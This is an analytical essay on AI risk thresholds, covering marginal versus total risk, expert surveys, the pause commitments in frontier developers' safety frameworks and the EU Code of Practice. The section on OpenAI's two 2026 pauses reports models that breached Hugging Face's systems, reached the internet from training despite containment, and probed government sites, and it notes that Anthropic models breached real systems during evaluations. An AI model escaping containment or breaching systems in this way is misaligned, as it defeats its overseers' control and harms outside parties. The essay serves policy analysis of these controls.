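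A regulator can also ask experts or the public what the limit should be. This gives the limit more legitimacy, but the people who answer face the same trade-offs. They must decide how much benefit justifies a given harm, how much developers should have to spend on safety, and whether a missed catastrophe is worse than a false alarm. People who worry more about missing a catastrophe will want a lower limit, to leave a margin for error. Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators should make these choices, because a developer keeps much of the profit while other people bear much of the risk.

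### Total risk or added risk

Regulators who agree on a risk threshold can still reach opposite conclusions about a model if one counts the total risk in the world and the other counts only the risk the model adds. The figures in the following example are illustrative, not estimates for a real model.

Suppose the limit is a 1 in 10,000 yearly probability of a mass-casualty event. With a certain model on the market, the probability is 3 in 10,000. Without it, the probability would be 2.5 in 10,000, because terrorists already exist and have other tools. The model fails if the limit applies to total risk, but passes if it applies to marginal risk, the risk the model adds, which is 0.5 in 10,000.

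Under a total risk test, every model would fail here, even a harmless one, because the world was over the limit before the model arrived. Withdrawing this model would still leave the risk at two and a half times the limit. Koessler and colleagues therefore prefer marginal risk where AI worsens an existing danger. They would state it in absolute terms, because a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks. If AI creates a new danger, such as a system that escapes human control, the baseline is zero and the two tests give the same result.

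A limit on marginal risk also has a flaw, because small increases add up. Suppose that five developers each release a model that adds 0.5 in 10,000 to the risk, and each compares the world with its own model to the world just before. All five pass, but the total risk doubles from 2.5 to 5 in 10,000. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic. They report that developers use several different baselines, including human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's previous model and competitors' models. Competitors' models are the most convenient baseline for a developer, because a new model adds almost no risk if a rival already sells an equally dangerous one. The rival can use the same argument.

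One remedy would be to fix the baseline at a certain date and limit the total risk that developers add after it. In the example, the first two models would use up the whole allowance of 1 in 10,000, and the third would fail even though it was no more dangerous than the others. Regulators would then have to decide how to divide the allowance, and each country's regulators would probably want a share for their own companies.

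All of this assumes the estimates are right. The next table shows what happens if the true risk is ten times lower or higher than estimated.

| Test (limit: 1 in 10,000) | Estimate | Ten times lower | Ten times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total risk | 3 in 10,000: fails | 0.3 in 10,000: passes | 30 in 10,000: fails |
| Added risk | 0.5 in 10,000: passes | 0.05 in 10,000: passes | 5 in 10,000: fails |

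An error much smaller than a factor of ten can reverse either verdict. The verdict on total risk changes if the estimate is a little more than three times too high. The verdict on added risk is more sensitive to error, because added risk is a small difference between two larger numbers. If the baseline is correct but the true probability with the model is 3.6 in 10,000 rather than 3, a difference of 20 per cent, the model adds 1.1 in 10,000 and fails.

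### How far the estimates can carry a limit

Researchers have tried to produce better estimates, mostly for cyberattacks. In the method that Jackson and colleagues describe in most detail, analysts choose typical attacks and use historical data to set a baseline for the number of attempts, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage done. Experts then use a model's scores on tests of hacking skill to estimate a range for how much such a model would change each quantity. A computer draws thousands of random values from these ranges to produce a range for the yearly damage.

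Suppose criminals attempt a certain attack 100 times a year, 5 per cent of attempts succeed and each success costs $1 million. The expected damage is $5 million a year. If AI raises the number of attempts to 150 and the success rate to 8 per cent, the expected damage rises to $12 million, so AI's marginal contribution is $7 million. Researchers have built nine such models of cyber risk.

The results depend heavily on assumptions that nobody can yet check. Most current risk models treat the steps of an attack as independent. Under that assumption, an attacker with a 50 per cent chance at each of four steps has an overall chance of about 6 per cent. But an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. If success at one step always meant success at the others, the overall chance would be 50 per cent, eight times as high. Assuming independence could therefore produce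 nearly all of the tenfold error in the table above.

Researchers also cannot test the risk models against outcomes, as an insurer can test a flood model against flood records, because the AI catastrophes that matter most have not happened. The baseline is becoming harder to establish too. Jackson and colleagues expect data on attacks without AI to become scarce as attackers build it into their ordinary work, and without such data nobody can calculate the marginal risk. Some researchers have asked language models to stand in for scarce human experts. This is cheap, and the models' answers have correlated well with those of humans in some tests, but the risk estimates then depend on the same kind of technology that is being assessed.

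Analysts can also only model some of the ways a disaster might happen, so participants in the 22-expert workshop behind the report suggested that many current methods give a lower bound on the risk. Showing that a model is within a limit requires an upper bound, so current methods are better suited to justifying a halt than a release. If the total risk from the modelled scenarios already exceeds the limit, and the estimates are sound, a regulator has grounds to act, because adding scenarios can only raise the total. But a total below the limit is little evidence that the model is safe.

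Risk models are better at comparisons than at estimating absolute levels of risk. Two models may give different estimates of the yearly damage and still both show that one safeguard would prevent more of it than another. A developer can use such comparisons to choose safeguards, but a regulator can't use them to determine whether the remaining risk is below 1 in 10,000.

Some of the same researchers had tried to get closer to a usable limit in a study of phishing, the use of fake messages to steal passwords or money. Their paper, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), proposes Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of causes and effects with a probability for each link. Unlike the simpler models, they can represent steps that depend on one another, and analysts can update them as new evidence arrives. The paper argues that thresholds should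 be quantitative but does not propose a definitive one. Phishing is also an unusually favourable case because it happens every day. Analysts have much less evidence about biological attacks or a loss of human control.

### A fixed line or a judgement each time

A regulator could apply a risk limit directly by forbidding the release of any model whose estimated risk exceeds it. This is the most common use of risk limits in other industries, where a company compares its estimate with the limit and adds safeguards until it passes. Koessler and colleagues would mainly use the limit to set capability thresholds, but they would keep the direct comparison as a check in case a capability threshold is in the wrong place or becomes outdated. For now, they think the limit should inform, but not determine, where capability thresholds are set and whether a model is released.

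A risk limit can bind a developer even if exceeding it doesn't automatically block a model's release. It could require the developer to run more tests, or to notify its board or a regulator with the power to veto the release.

The best argument for setting a limit in advance is that a developer that has already paid for a large training run has every reason to find the resulting risk acceptable, however high it is. The developer can't argue about a limit that is already set, but it can still argue about the risk estimate, and Koessler and colleagues concede that a limit increases the temptation to produce a low one. They suggest that regulators check the figures, or that developers have a different assessor estimate each step of an attack, so that no single assessor can easily steer the total. For example, one would estimate how much a model helps terrorists acquire a pathogen, and another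 how much it helps them release it.

A fixed risk limit can also make different dangers comparable. Without one, a developer might unknowingly tolerate far more expected deaths from cyberattacks than from biological weapons, because it set the two capability thresholds separately. The comparison only works for harms measured in a common unit. Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, likens the Act's banned uses to the top British band and its "high-risk" systems to the middle one, but notes that the Act gives no numbers for harms to rights, such as how much bias is acceptable. A limit on expected deaths would not help with those harms, which somebody has to judge case by case.

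Some opponents object to the whole idea. They argue, much as Germany, France and Italy did in 2023, that a general-purpose model is like electricity and its maker cannot answer for every use. Koessler and colleagues accept part of this argument and would narrow the limit's scope. They say it would make most sense for single events that cause large-scale harm, where there is no company further down the chain to hold responsible.

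Supporters of case-by-case judgement also complain that a fixed limit, like the AI Act's, ignores the benefits of a particular model. Regulators could instead count the benefits once, when they set the limit, as lawmakers did for the uses the Act bans. Countries are also more likely to agree on a limit beforehand, when nobody knows whose model will cross it first. If regulators weigh benefits model by model, the developer's home country will count the jobs and tax revenue, and other countries will see mostly the risk.

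The British scheme combines the two approaches, with fixed lines at the top and bottom and judgement in between. It would suit AI too, but the middle band would be very wide. If the limit were 1 in 10,000 and estimates may be wrong by a factor of ten, a regulator could be sure that a risk was too high only if the estimate was above 1 in 1,000, and sure that it was low enough only if the estimate was below 1 in 100,000. Both figures from the worked example, 3 and 0.5 in 10,000, fall in between. Until estimates improve, most hard cases will need judgement whatever the rule.

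### What experts would accept

The survey by Schuett and colleagues gives some idea of how much support a fixed line would have. In September and October 2024 they showed 98 statements to experts, who rated each from -2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). The results, published in August 2025, include these averages:

| Statement, shortened | Average |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify whether a model exceeds a threshold | 1.56 |
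| There should be a risk threshold above which risk is unacceptable | 1.25 |
| Different harms should have different risk thresholds | 1.22 |
| Countries should harmonise their thresholds | 1.14 |
| Red lines should determine whether to roll back or shut down a deployed system | 1.07 |
| Capability thresholds should determine the same | 0.71 |
| Risk thresholds should not be part of a strict decision rule | 0.00 |
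| There should be a single risk threshold for unacceptable risks | -0.67 |

The experts supported having a risk threshold much more than automatically banning the deployment of any system that exceeds it. On average, they were exactly neutral on a statement that opposed such a ban because risk estimates are unreliable. They did agree (1.23) that the lack of reliable methods for estimating risk makes thresholds hard to set and apply. A participant in a separate public consultation also said that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability."

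The experts wanted separate limits for separate harms, such as deaths and economic damage, and they wanted countries to harmonise them. The negative score for a single threshold therefore doesn't mean that they opposed thresholds shared across countries. But the statement on harmonisation said only that countries should, as much as possible, set thresholds "in similar ways". An expert could agree with that and still expect Switzerland and Britain to choose different numbers.

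The experts showed little agreement on how to justify a risk level. They gave almost the same mild support to expert opinion (0.63), limits from other industries (0.61) and cost-benefit analysis (0.59), and none to the risks that people accept in daily life (-0.02). They were clearer about who should decide. They rejected thresholds set by companies alone (-1.43) and, less firmly, by governments alone (-0.42). They preferred panels that include both, along with academics, civil society and the people affected (1.08).

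Respondents from the private sector were more sceptical of several measures than other respondents. They averaged -0.08 on whether capability thresholds should follow from risk thresholds, against 0.70 for everyone else. They were also less keen on telling an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold (0.50 against 1.33). The widest gap was over using training compute to pick out models for closer scrutiny, which they mildly opposed (-0.17) and the others supported (0.79). These gaps may rest on very few people. The averages that the survey reports for such comparisons are all multiples of one-twelfth for the private sector and one-thirty-third for the others, which suggests groups of about 12 and 33.

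The sample as a whole also has limits. Of 379 people invited, 166 took part and 116 finished. Most of the invitations went to the expert network of the OECD, an organisation of mainly rich countries, and about 60 per cent of those who gave their location lived in the United States, Britain or France. The survey also had no question on whether thresholds are a good idea, so people who doubted it had to say so in the comments. The averages are decent evidence of what a largely Western group of specialists would accept, but much weaker evidence of what China or the companies that would have to stop would accept.

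## What developers have promised to stop for

Experts may reject thresholds that companies set alone, but few other capability thresholds exist. Most company thresholds go back to the AI Seoul Summit, which Britain and South Korea hosted in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, France's Mistral and China's Zhipu among the signatories. More companies joined later, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

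The law firm Freshfields reports in *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* that each company agreed to publish the thresholds at which it would consider a risk intolerable unless mitigated. Each company also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if mitigations could not keep the risk below those thresholds. The details were due before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

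The promise covers development as well as release, so a company might have to pause training, and it makes no exception for a company whose rivals carry on. But each company writes its own thresholds and judges for itself whether it has crossed them. A company could keep its word by setting a threshold that no model is likely to reach, or by counting only marginal risk.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), of the non-profit SaferAI, graded the safety frameworks that twelve companies had published, using 65 criteria adapted from risk management in other dangerous industries. They wanted to know what the frameworks commit each company to do. The commitments of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind depend on the danger, on what rivals do, and on the version of the framework.

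### Biological weapons

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* reached version 3.4 on 8 July 2026. OpenAI released the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025, and Google DeepMind released the third version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* that September. All three set capability thresholds for biological weapons. The last column of the table shows what each company has promised to halt if it lacks the required safeguards.

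| Developer and level | What the model can do | Safeguards | What halts without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | Significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use weapons with catastrophic potential | Filters, access controls, tests by people trying to defeat the filters, protection against theft | Nothing specified |
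| Anthropic, new weapons | Replace one of the few hundred top specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to create a weapon at least as harmful as COVID-19 | Protections at least as strong, covering more uses | Nothing specified |
| OpenAI, "High" | Give novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Enough to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of release | Release |
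| OpenAI, "Critical" | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole process without human intervention | The same, but during development too | Further development |
| Google DeepMind | Help people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Protection against theft, and an approved safety case (a structured argument that the model is safe enough) | General release |

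The lower thresholds of Anthropic and OpenAI cover help to nearly the same kind of person, since OpenAI counts anyone with a basic relevant technical background as a novice, so a model that crosses one probably crosses the other. Google DeepMind's threshold is harder to compare because it refers to expected harm. To apply it strictly, the company would have to estimate how many people would try to build a weapon as well as how much the model would help them. None of the three companies defines how much help is "significant" or "meaningful", so two of them could run the same trial, get the same result and disagree about whether the model had crossed the threshold.

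The frameworks differ more over what happens once a model reaches a threshold. OpenAI will not release a model at the High level until it has reduced the risk enough. At the Critical level, it must also reduce the risk enough during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. Under its framework, further development should halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard. This is the clearest promise to pause training in the three frameworks.

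OpenAI's newer promise is a little less clear than the one it replaced. In February 2025, OpenAI's *Paris summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025) still described a 2023 rule that a model could be developed further only if its risk after safeguards was rated "high" or below. Under the newer framework, the company rates the model's capability and judges whether the safeguards are sufficient, but does not score the remaining risk separately.

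Anthropic separates what it plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For new biological weapons, it plans to extend its existing protections and advise policymakers on detecting the most worrying threats. It recommends a much stricter standard for the industry but does not promise to meet it alone. Under that standard, developers should make a strong argument that even well-funded groups could not use the model, or a stolen copy, to become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to require roughly the fourth of five security levels defined by the think tank RAND, which would stop most operations by the most capable states.

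The people who decide whether to go ahead all work for the company or sit on its governing bodies. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees them. At Google DeepMind, internal councils decide. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead.

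### Automated AI research

A model that could do AI research might help its developer build a stronger one, which could then build a still stronger one. Most of the danger arises inside the company, so withholding release does little to reduce it. Developers have also struggled to define the threshold for this capability.

| Developer and level | What the model can do | What halts without safeguards |
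|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or double the pace of AI progress | Development and release, but only in certain competitive situations |
| OpenAI, "High" | Help as much as a strong mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher, compared with 2024 | Release |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | Work as a superhuman research scientist, or produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time needed in 2024, for several months | Further development |
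| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Speed up AI progress substantially from historical rates | General release and large-scale internal use |
| Google DeepMind, automation | Do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at comparable cost | General release and large-scale internal use |

Google DeepMind recommends security comparable to RAND's fourth level for models that reach its automation level. Anthropic plans to log all critical AI-development work, use AI to search the logs for problems, systematically test how its models behave, and have at least one outside reviewer examine its published risk reports. It says it alone cannot guarantee the safety of such advanced AI.

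In Anthropic's example of "double the pace", developers normally use three times as much compute each year and better algorithms make each operation three times as useful, for a ninefold yearly gain. The threshold is two years of that progress in one year, or an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). On the same arithmetic, OpenAI's five times the speed would mean a gain of 9^5, or about 59,000-fold, in one year. The comparison is rough because the two companies start from different baselines, but the gap is large. If progress tripled in speed, Anthropic would probably count its threshold as crossed while OpenAI would not, unless OpenAI also concluded that it had a superhuman research scientist.

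The company must also work out how fast progress would have been without AI. Suppose that progress would have slowed to a threefold gain a year, but AI tools keep it at ninefold. Anthropic would say the tools have doubled the pace, because a ninefold gain equals two successive threefold gains. The model still doesn't cross the threshold, since Anthropic also requires double the fastest pace it has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. Anthropic settled this in July 2026, reasoning that such a trend might continue rather than accelerate. A regulator worried about how much researchers already depended on AI might reasonably choose the opposite rule.

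Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy had a lower threshold, for a model able to fully automate entry-level AI research. On 10 February, Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 didn't cross it, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. Two weeks later, it published a completely rewritten policy without that threshold. A vaguer one partly replaced it, covering AI systems that a company relies on heavily and that could plausibly sabotage its work. The timing doesn't prove that Anthropic removed the old threshold because a model was about to cross it, but it does show that a fixed threshold does little to constrain a company that is free to change it.

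### What happens if a rival goes ahead

All three companies have qualified their promises, because a company that stops alone may lose customers and researchers, and someone else may release a dangerous model anyway.

In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a "high-risk" system without comparable safeguards (*OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements*, 2025). It would first have to confirm that this had happened, announce the change, and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. That last condition is weaker than it sounds, because if the other developer had almost no safeguards, OpenAI could greatly reduce its own and still meet it.

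Google DeepMind's clause is broader. The company wrote in February 2025 that some safeguards are much less effective unless everyone adopts them, and that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted them too.

Anthropic's position changed the most. The research organisation GovAI recounts in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that in September 2023 the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of danger. It allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state recklessly building AI. In October 2024 it kept pausing as the default but widened the exception. If a rival passed a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards and this posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, provided that it acknowledged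 the danger and pressed the US government to regulate.

Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite reversed this. The company now commits to delaying AI development and deployment in two situations, both of which require a model that crosses its threshold for automated AI research. In the first, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong safety argument. It must then reduce overall risk as much as they have before it continues.

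Neither commitment covers the case that first worried Anthropic, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. They also don't cover a model whose only danger is biological weapons. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a commitment applies. Both require evidence about competitors, so the company will usually be free to continue when it is uncertain. If a competitor adopts a better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

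Anthropic can still pause whenever it likes, as it made explicit in April 2026. In its current policy, it also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but this is a statement of intent, and outsiders can't tell when Anthropic has broken it.

Anthropic's reason is that the danger depends on what all developers do. If it paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and it would lose its ability to do safety research on the leading models. It says this looks likely enough to prepare for, but doesn't say it has happened. It also found lists of required controls too rigid for models that don't exist yet, and now prefers to ask what a convincing safety argument would have to show.

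The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replied that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments" and would now release models whenever its own arguments seemed reasonable to it. He credited the company with admitting this openly instead of quietly breaking the promise later. Others felt misled, and one commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast. The image comes from Odysseus, who had his crew tie him up because he knew he would want to be free when he heard the Sirens.

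The critics have the stronger argument about the promise itself. Anthropic could foresee in 2023 that rivals would compete with it, and a promise to stop that a developer drops under competition offers little protection when it is most needed. But the critics haven't shown that the world would be safer if one developer paused alone. That depends on how quickly others would catch up and how much more careless they would be, which nobody knows. Anthropic's reasoning is least convincing when the company is well ahead of everyone else, and in that case it still promises to delay.

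The new policy does make it harder for Anthropic to use other companies as an excuse for going ahead. If it proceeds largely because its marginal risk is small, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report. The trust elects members of the board and has no financial stake in the company. Anthropic must also describe how its safeguards compare with those of competitors. It has promised to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if other companies' models are just as dangerous, so the report could disclose that Anthropic is continuing with a model it considers dangerous.

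In the long run, Anthropic wants outside bodies to decide which developers must make a safety argument and whether the argument is good enough. It also wants countries to harmonise the evidence they require. This is consistent with its view that no single developer's restraint can be trusted to hold, though it is an unusual position for a company with such a detailed policy of its own.

### Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers

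Meta's February 2025 framework comes closest to a simple halting rule. The company would stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" one of its catastrophic scenarios, and would not release a model that gave significant help towards one. But because of the word "uniquely", the commitment to stop development would not apply if another company's model already made the same attack possible, however dangerous Meta's model was.

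xAI limits its models to answering 1 in 20 restricted questions. This limit is easier to check than the thresholds of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, but it measures whether a model refuses to answer, not whether it has dangerous knowledge. A model with dangerous knowledge and a good filter passes, even if somebody could make it dangerous again by removing the filter. This is a serious weakness for a developer that publishes weights.

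None of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues graded came from a Chinese developer, though Zhipu, unlike DeepSeek and Alibaba, had signed at Seoul. The nearest Chinese equivalent is a framework with red lines that the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, proposed in July 2025. It does not commit the companies that build most of China's leading models, so an American developer can easily find a rival that has made no comparable promises.

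### OpenAI's two pauses

In 2026 OpenAI twice stopped part of its work on its most capable models. Both pauses began after one of its models did something it was not supposed to be able to do, although a written threshold also contributed to the August pause.

The first came after an unreleased OpenAI model breached Hugging Face's systems, an incident that became public in July. OpenAI immediately stopped some uses of its leading models in research. On 7 August, it announced it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, and paused the less secure work, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

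On 18 August OpenAI disclosed a larger measure, a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model is rewarded for good results. The pause had ended by then, but the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were many tasks involving Astra. Smaller-scale training and evaluations continued. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that research in other areas and work on products for customers also continued.

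The threshold clearly had some effect. Once OpenAI suspected that Astra was at the Critical level, it required its strictest security for work on the model and stopped tasks that didn't meet that standard. But it gave two reasons for slowing down, the breach and the evidence about Astra, and didn't attribute the two-week pause to either one alone. OpenAI formally found that Astra had reached the Critical level only on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, after the pause had ended. Sam Altman, the chief executive, explained the decision to slow down in a post quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), writing that OpenAI had always said it would act "if we felt that model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety and alignment".

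Acting on a suspicion was sensible, since a company that waits for proof may act too late. It is less clear whether OpenAI kept strictly to its framework, which called for a halt to development until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards for a Critical model. OpenAI could argue that the new security requirements were those safeguards, so work that met them could continue. A stricter reading is that OpenAI should have stopped all work on Astra on 7 August and restarted only when all the safeguards were ready. OpenAI can choose either reading under the framework.

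OpenAI also set its own conditions for restarting. It reviewed each research task separately and let it resume once it met the new security standard, giving priority to safety work. For the largest run, it wanted more evidence that its models behaved as intended and that the safeguards worked, but it published no score that would count as enough. It also adopted a stricter alarm instead of a capability threshold. If monitoring found a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

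OpenAI estimated that the monitoring alone took about 20 per cent as much compute as running the monitored models, and reported that the measures were very expensive and delayed its research. Companies do sometimes stop even when it hurts them, which counts against the most cynical view of their promises.

The second pause began after a model in training reached the public internet on 20 September, which was supposed to be impossible. No capability threshold was involved. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reported that OpenAI stopped that run and, several days later, widened the pause to all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and to their use with tools. The pause ended on 1 October.

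OpenAI said its safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption turned out to be false, which invalidated part of the argument for continuing. This kind of trigger is useful because nobody has to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. The developer writes down beforehand the conditions that must hold for training to be safe, and stops when one of them doesn't. A regulator could adopt the same rule if it had seen the safety case.

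Before restarting, OpenAI required itself to confirm that it had closed the gap and to have people attack the system again to look for others. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) quotes a looser condition, that the company would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". OpenAI also expected to have to pause again. No outside body had to agree that the conditions had been met in either pause.

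OpenAI has since turned some of these lessons into standing rules. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any such training run at the frontier. It called full safety cases an aspiration, because new abilities emerge with each generation of models. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for research, internal use and public release. Frontier training now runs without an internet connection, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. In research, model output must stop within 35 seconds of an order to halt, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The 35 seconds don't include the time needed to notice a problem and decide to halt.

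Anthropic, which had pioneered the written promise to pause, carried on that summer, while OpenAI stopped for reasons that its written thresholds only partly covered. Anthropic had found that its own models had also breached real systems during evaluations, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In August it nonetheless said that a pause on its most capable models would not be necessary if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. The two companies' breaches may have differed in seriousness, which limits the comparison.

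The thresholds are also changing. Axios reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical levels, most of which date from 2023. OpenAI says the new version will better reflect what future models can do, and it may well be stricter. But no model was near the 2023 thresholds when OpenAI wrote them, and it is now revising them after an expensive model has crossed one.

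The promises developers make to regulators may differ from those they make to the public. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's duties in the EU and California and depends on legal compute thresholds. Its separate Preparedness Framework does not depend on those thresholds and may define catastrophic risk differently. Anthropic also handles legal definitions in separate documents. A developer could therefore break its best-known promise to pause without breaking its commitments to a regulator, unless the law requires it to keep that promise.

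## How the EU Code of Practice turns developers' own limits into a legal test

EU law comes close to imposing such a requirement. A developer that signs the Code of Practice agrees to write down in advance how it will decide whether a model's risk is acceptable, and not to go ahead with a model that fails. It must also give its rules and reasons to the AI Office, which can then judge the developer partly by the developer's own limits.

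### Why the Act needed a code

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers to mitigate systemic risks but doesn't specify by how much. Cutting the risk of a major cyberattack by a tenth would count as mitigation, and so would cutting it to almost nothing. The think tank CSET (2025) calls the Act "relatively vague" on how developers should meet its requirements.

As a product-safety law, the EU AI Act relies heavily on harmonised standards written by European standards bodies, according to CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. For general-purpose models, Article 56 provides for a code of practice that can be used until such a standard exists.

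The AI Office chose 13 independent experts without financial interests in the matter to write the Code. Nine of them, led by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, wrote the Safety and Security chapter, which contains the rules on halting. Two of the nine, Markus Anderljung and Marta Ziosi, have also co-written papers on AI risk thresholds and risk management. According to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the experts received 427 submissions before they started writing, 354 on their first draft and 336 on their second. They also held workshops for developers and met representatives of national governments and the European Parliament. The final text was due by 2 May 2025 under the Act, but the Commission published it on 10 July.

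### What changed between the drafts

All four versions of the chapter sort risks into tiers that developers define themselves. The versions differ in how much say others have and in what a developer must do when the risk is too high.

| Version | Who sets the tiers | What follows when the risk is too high |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | The developer, with the question of a common standard left open | The risk is "intolerable" without appropriate safeguards |
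| December 2024 | The developer, if possible on a scale common to all signatories and following any AI Office guidance on the unacceptable level | Development and deployment stop under conditions the developer has stated in advance |
| March 2025 | The developer, with no common scale | The developer reduces the risk, or withholds, restricts, withdraws or recalls the model, or "otherwise" addresses the risk |
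| July 2025 | The developer, in terms of capabilities | No further development, release or use until the developer finds the risk acceptable |

In the first draft of the Code, the European Commission's experts asked readers what the risk tiers should be and whether a consensus was forming. The Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, of December 2024, came closest to a common threshold. It required developers to set an unacceptable tier for every risk they identified and, where possible, to define their tiers on a "fixed and comparable scale across Signatories". The AI Office could also have issued guidance on which level was unacceptable, which developers would have had to follow.

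The experts dropped the common scale in March 2025. In their notes to the European Commission's third draft, they explained that it contradicted developers' freedom to define tiers in different ways. This was fair at the time, because one developer could use capabilities and another expected harm, and the two can't share a scale without a reliable way to convert between them. The final text requires every tier to be based on capabilities, which removes much of the contradiction, but the common scale did not return.

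The third draft also required tiers only for a set list of risks. The experts attributed this change to "stakeholder feedback" without naming a company or group. At least one developer, Hugging Face, welcomed the rules on acceptable risk. In *EU AI Act*, its comment on the third draft, it said the rules would make release decisions more transparent, but it objected to two of the risk categories.

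The final text loosened the rules again by no longer requiring a tier labelled "unacceptable". This matters less than it seems, because earlier drafts already let developers define that tier as unacceptable only without safeguards. The final text also made large-scale illegal discrimination, which the first two drafts required every developer to assess, one of many examples to consider. It omits the instruction to align tiers with AI Office guidance, but signatories must still read the whole chapter together with any guidance the Office issues on the Act. The Office could therefore still publish its view of an acceptable level of risk without reopening the Code.

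The final text, from July, is stricter about the decision to halt than the third draft, from March. Under the draft, developers would have compared a model's risk with their criteria "to inform" their decision. The final text commits them to proceed only if the risk is acceptable.

### What a signatory promises

Commitment 4 of the final text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers how a developer decides whether risk is acceptable (Measure 4.1) and what it does next (Measure 4.2). The developer must adopt its safety framework, including its acceptance criteria, at least two weeks before it puts the model on the EU market. It must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.

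Every signatory must write tiers for four specified risks:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons: the model makes attacks or accidents significantly easier to cause, or more harmful.
- Cyber offence: the model enables large, sophisticated attacks, for example on power or water supplies.
- Harmful manipulation: the model distorts the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.
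- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.

Developers must also look for other systemic risks, but may use different criteria if tiers don't suit those risks. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. A developer whose model reaches the top tier therefore has to add a higher one. Developers must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier their models have reached, which gives the AI Office some warning.

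The developer then adds a safety margin, which has to allow for tests that miss some of what a model can do, abilities that improve after the test, and users who get around the safeguards. The Code sets no minimum size for this margin. It asks the developer to estimate the probability and severity of each risk, but accepts a word such as "moderate" in place of numbers.

Measure 4.1 requires signatories to decide on the overall risk as well as each separate risk. This partly answers the complaint by Ziosi and colleagues that developers seldom explain how they combine risks, since a signatory must now describe its method, though the Code doesn't supply one. The Code also refers to risks "stemming from the model" without naming a baseline, so a developer might still argue that its model adds little risk beyond that of a model a rival already sells.

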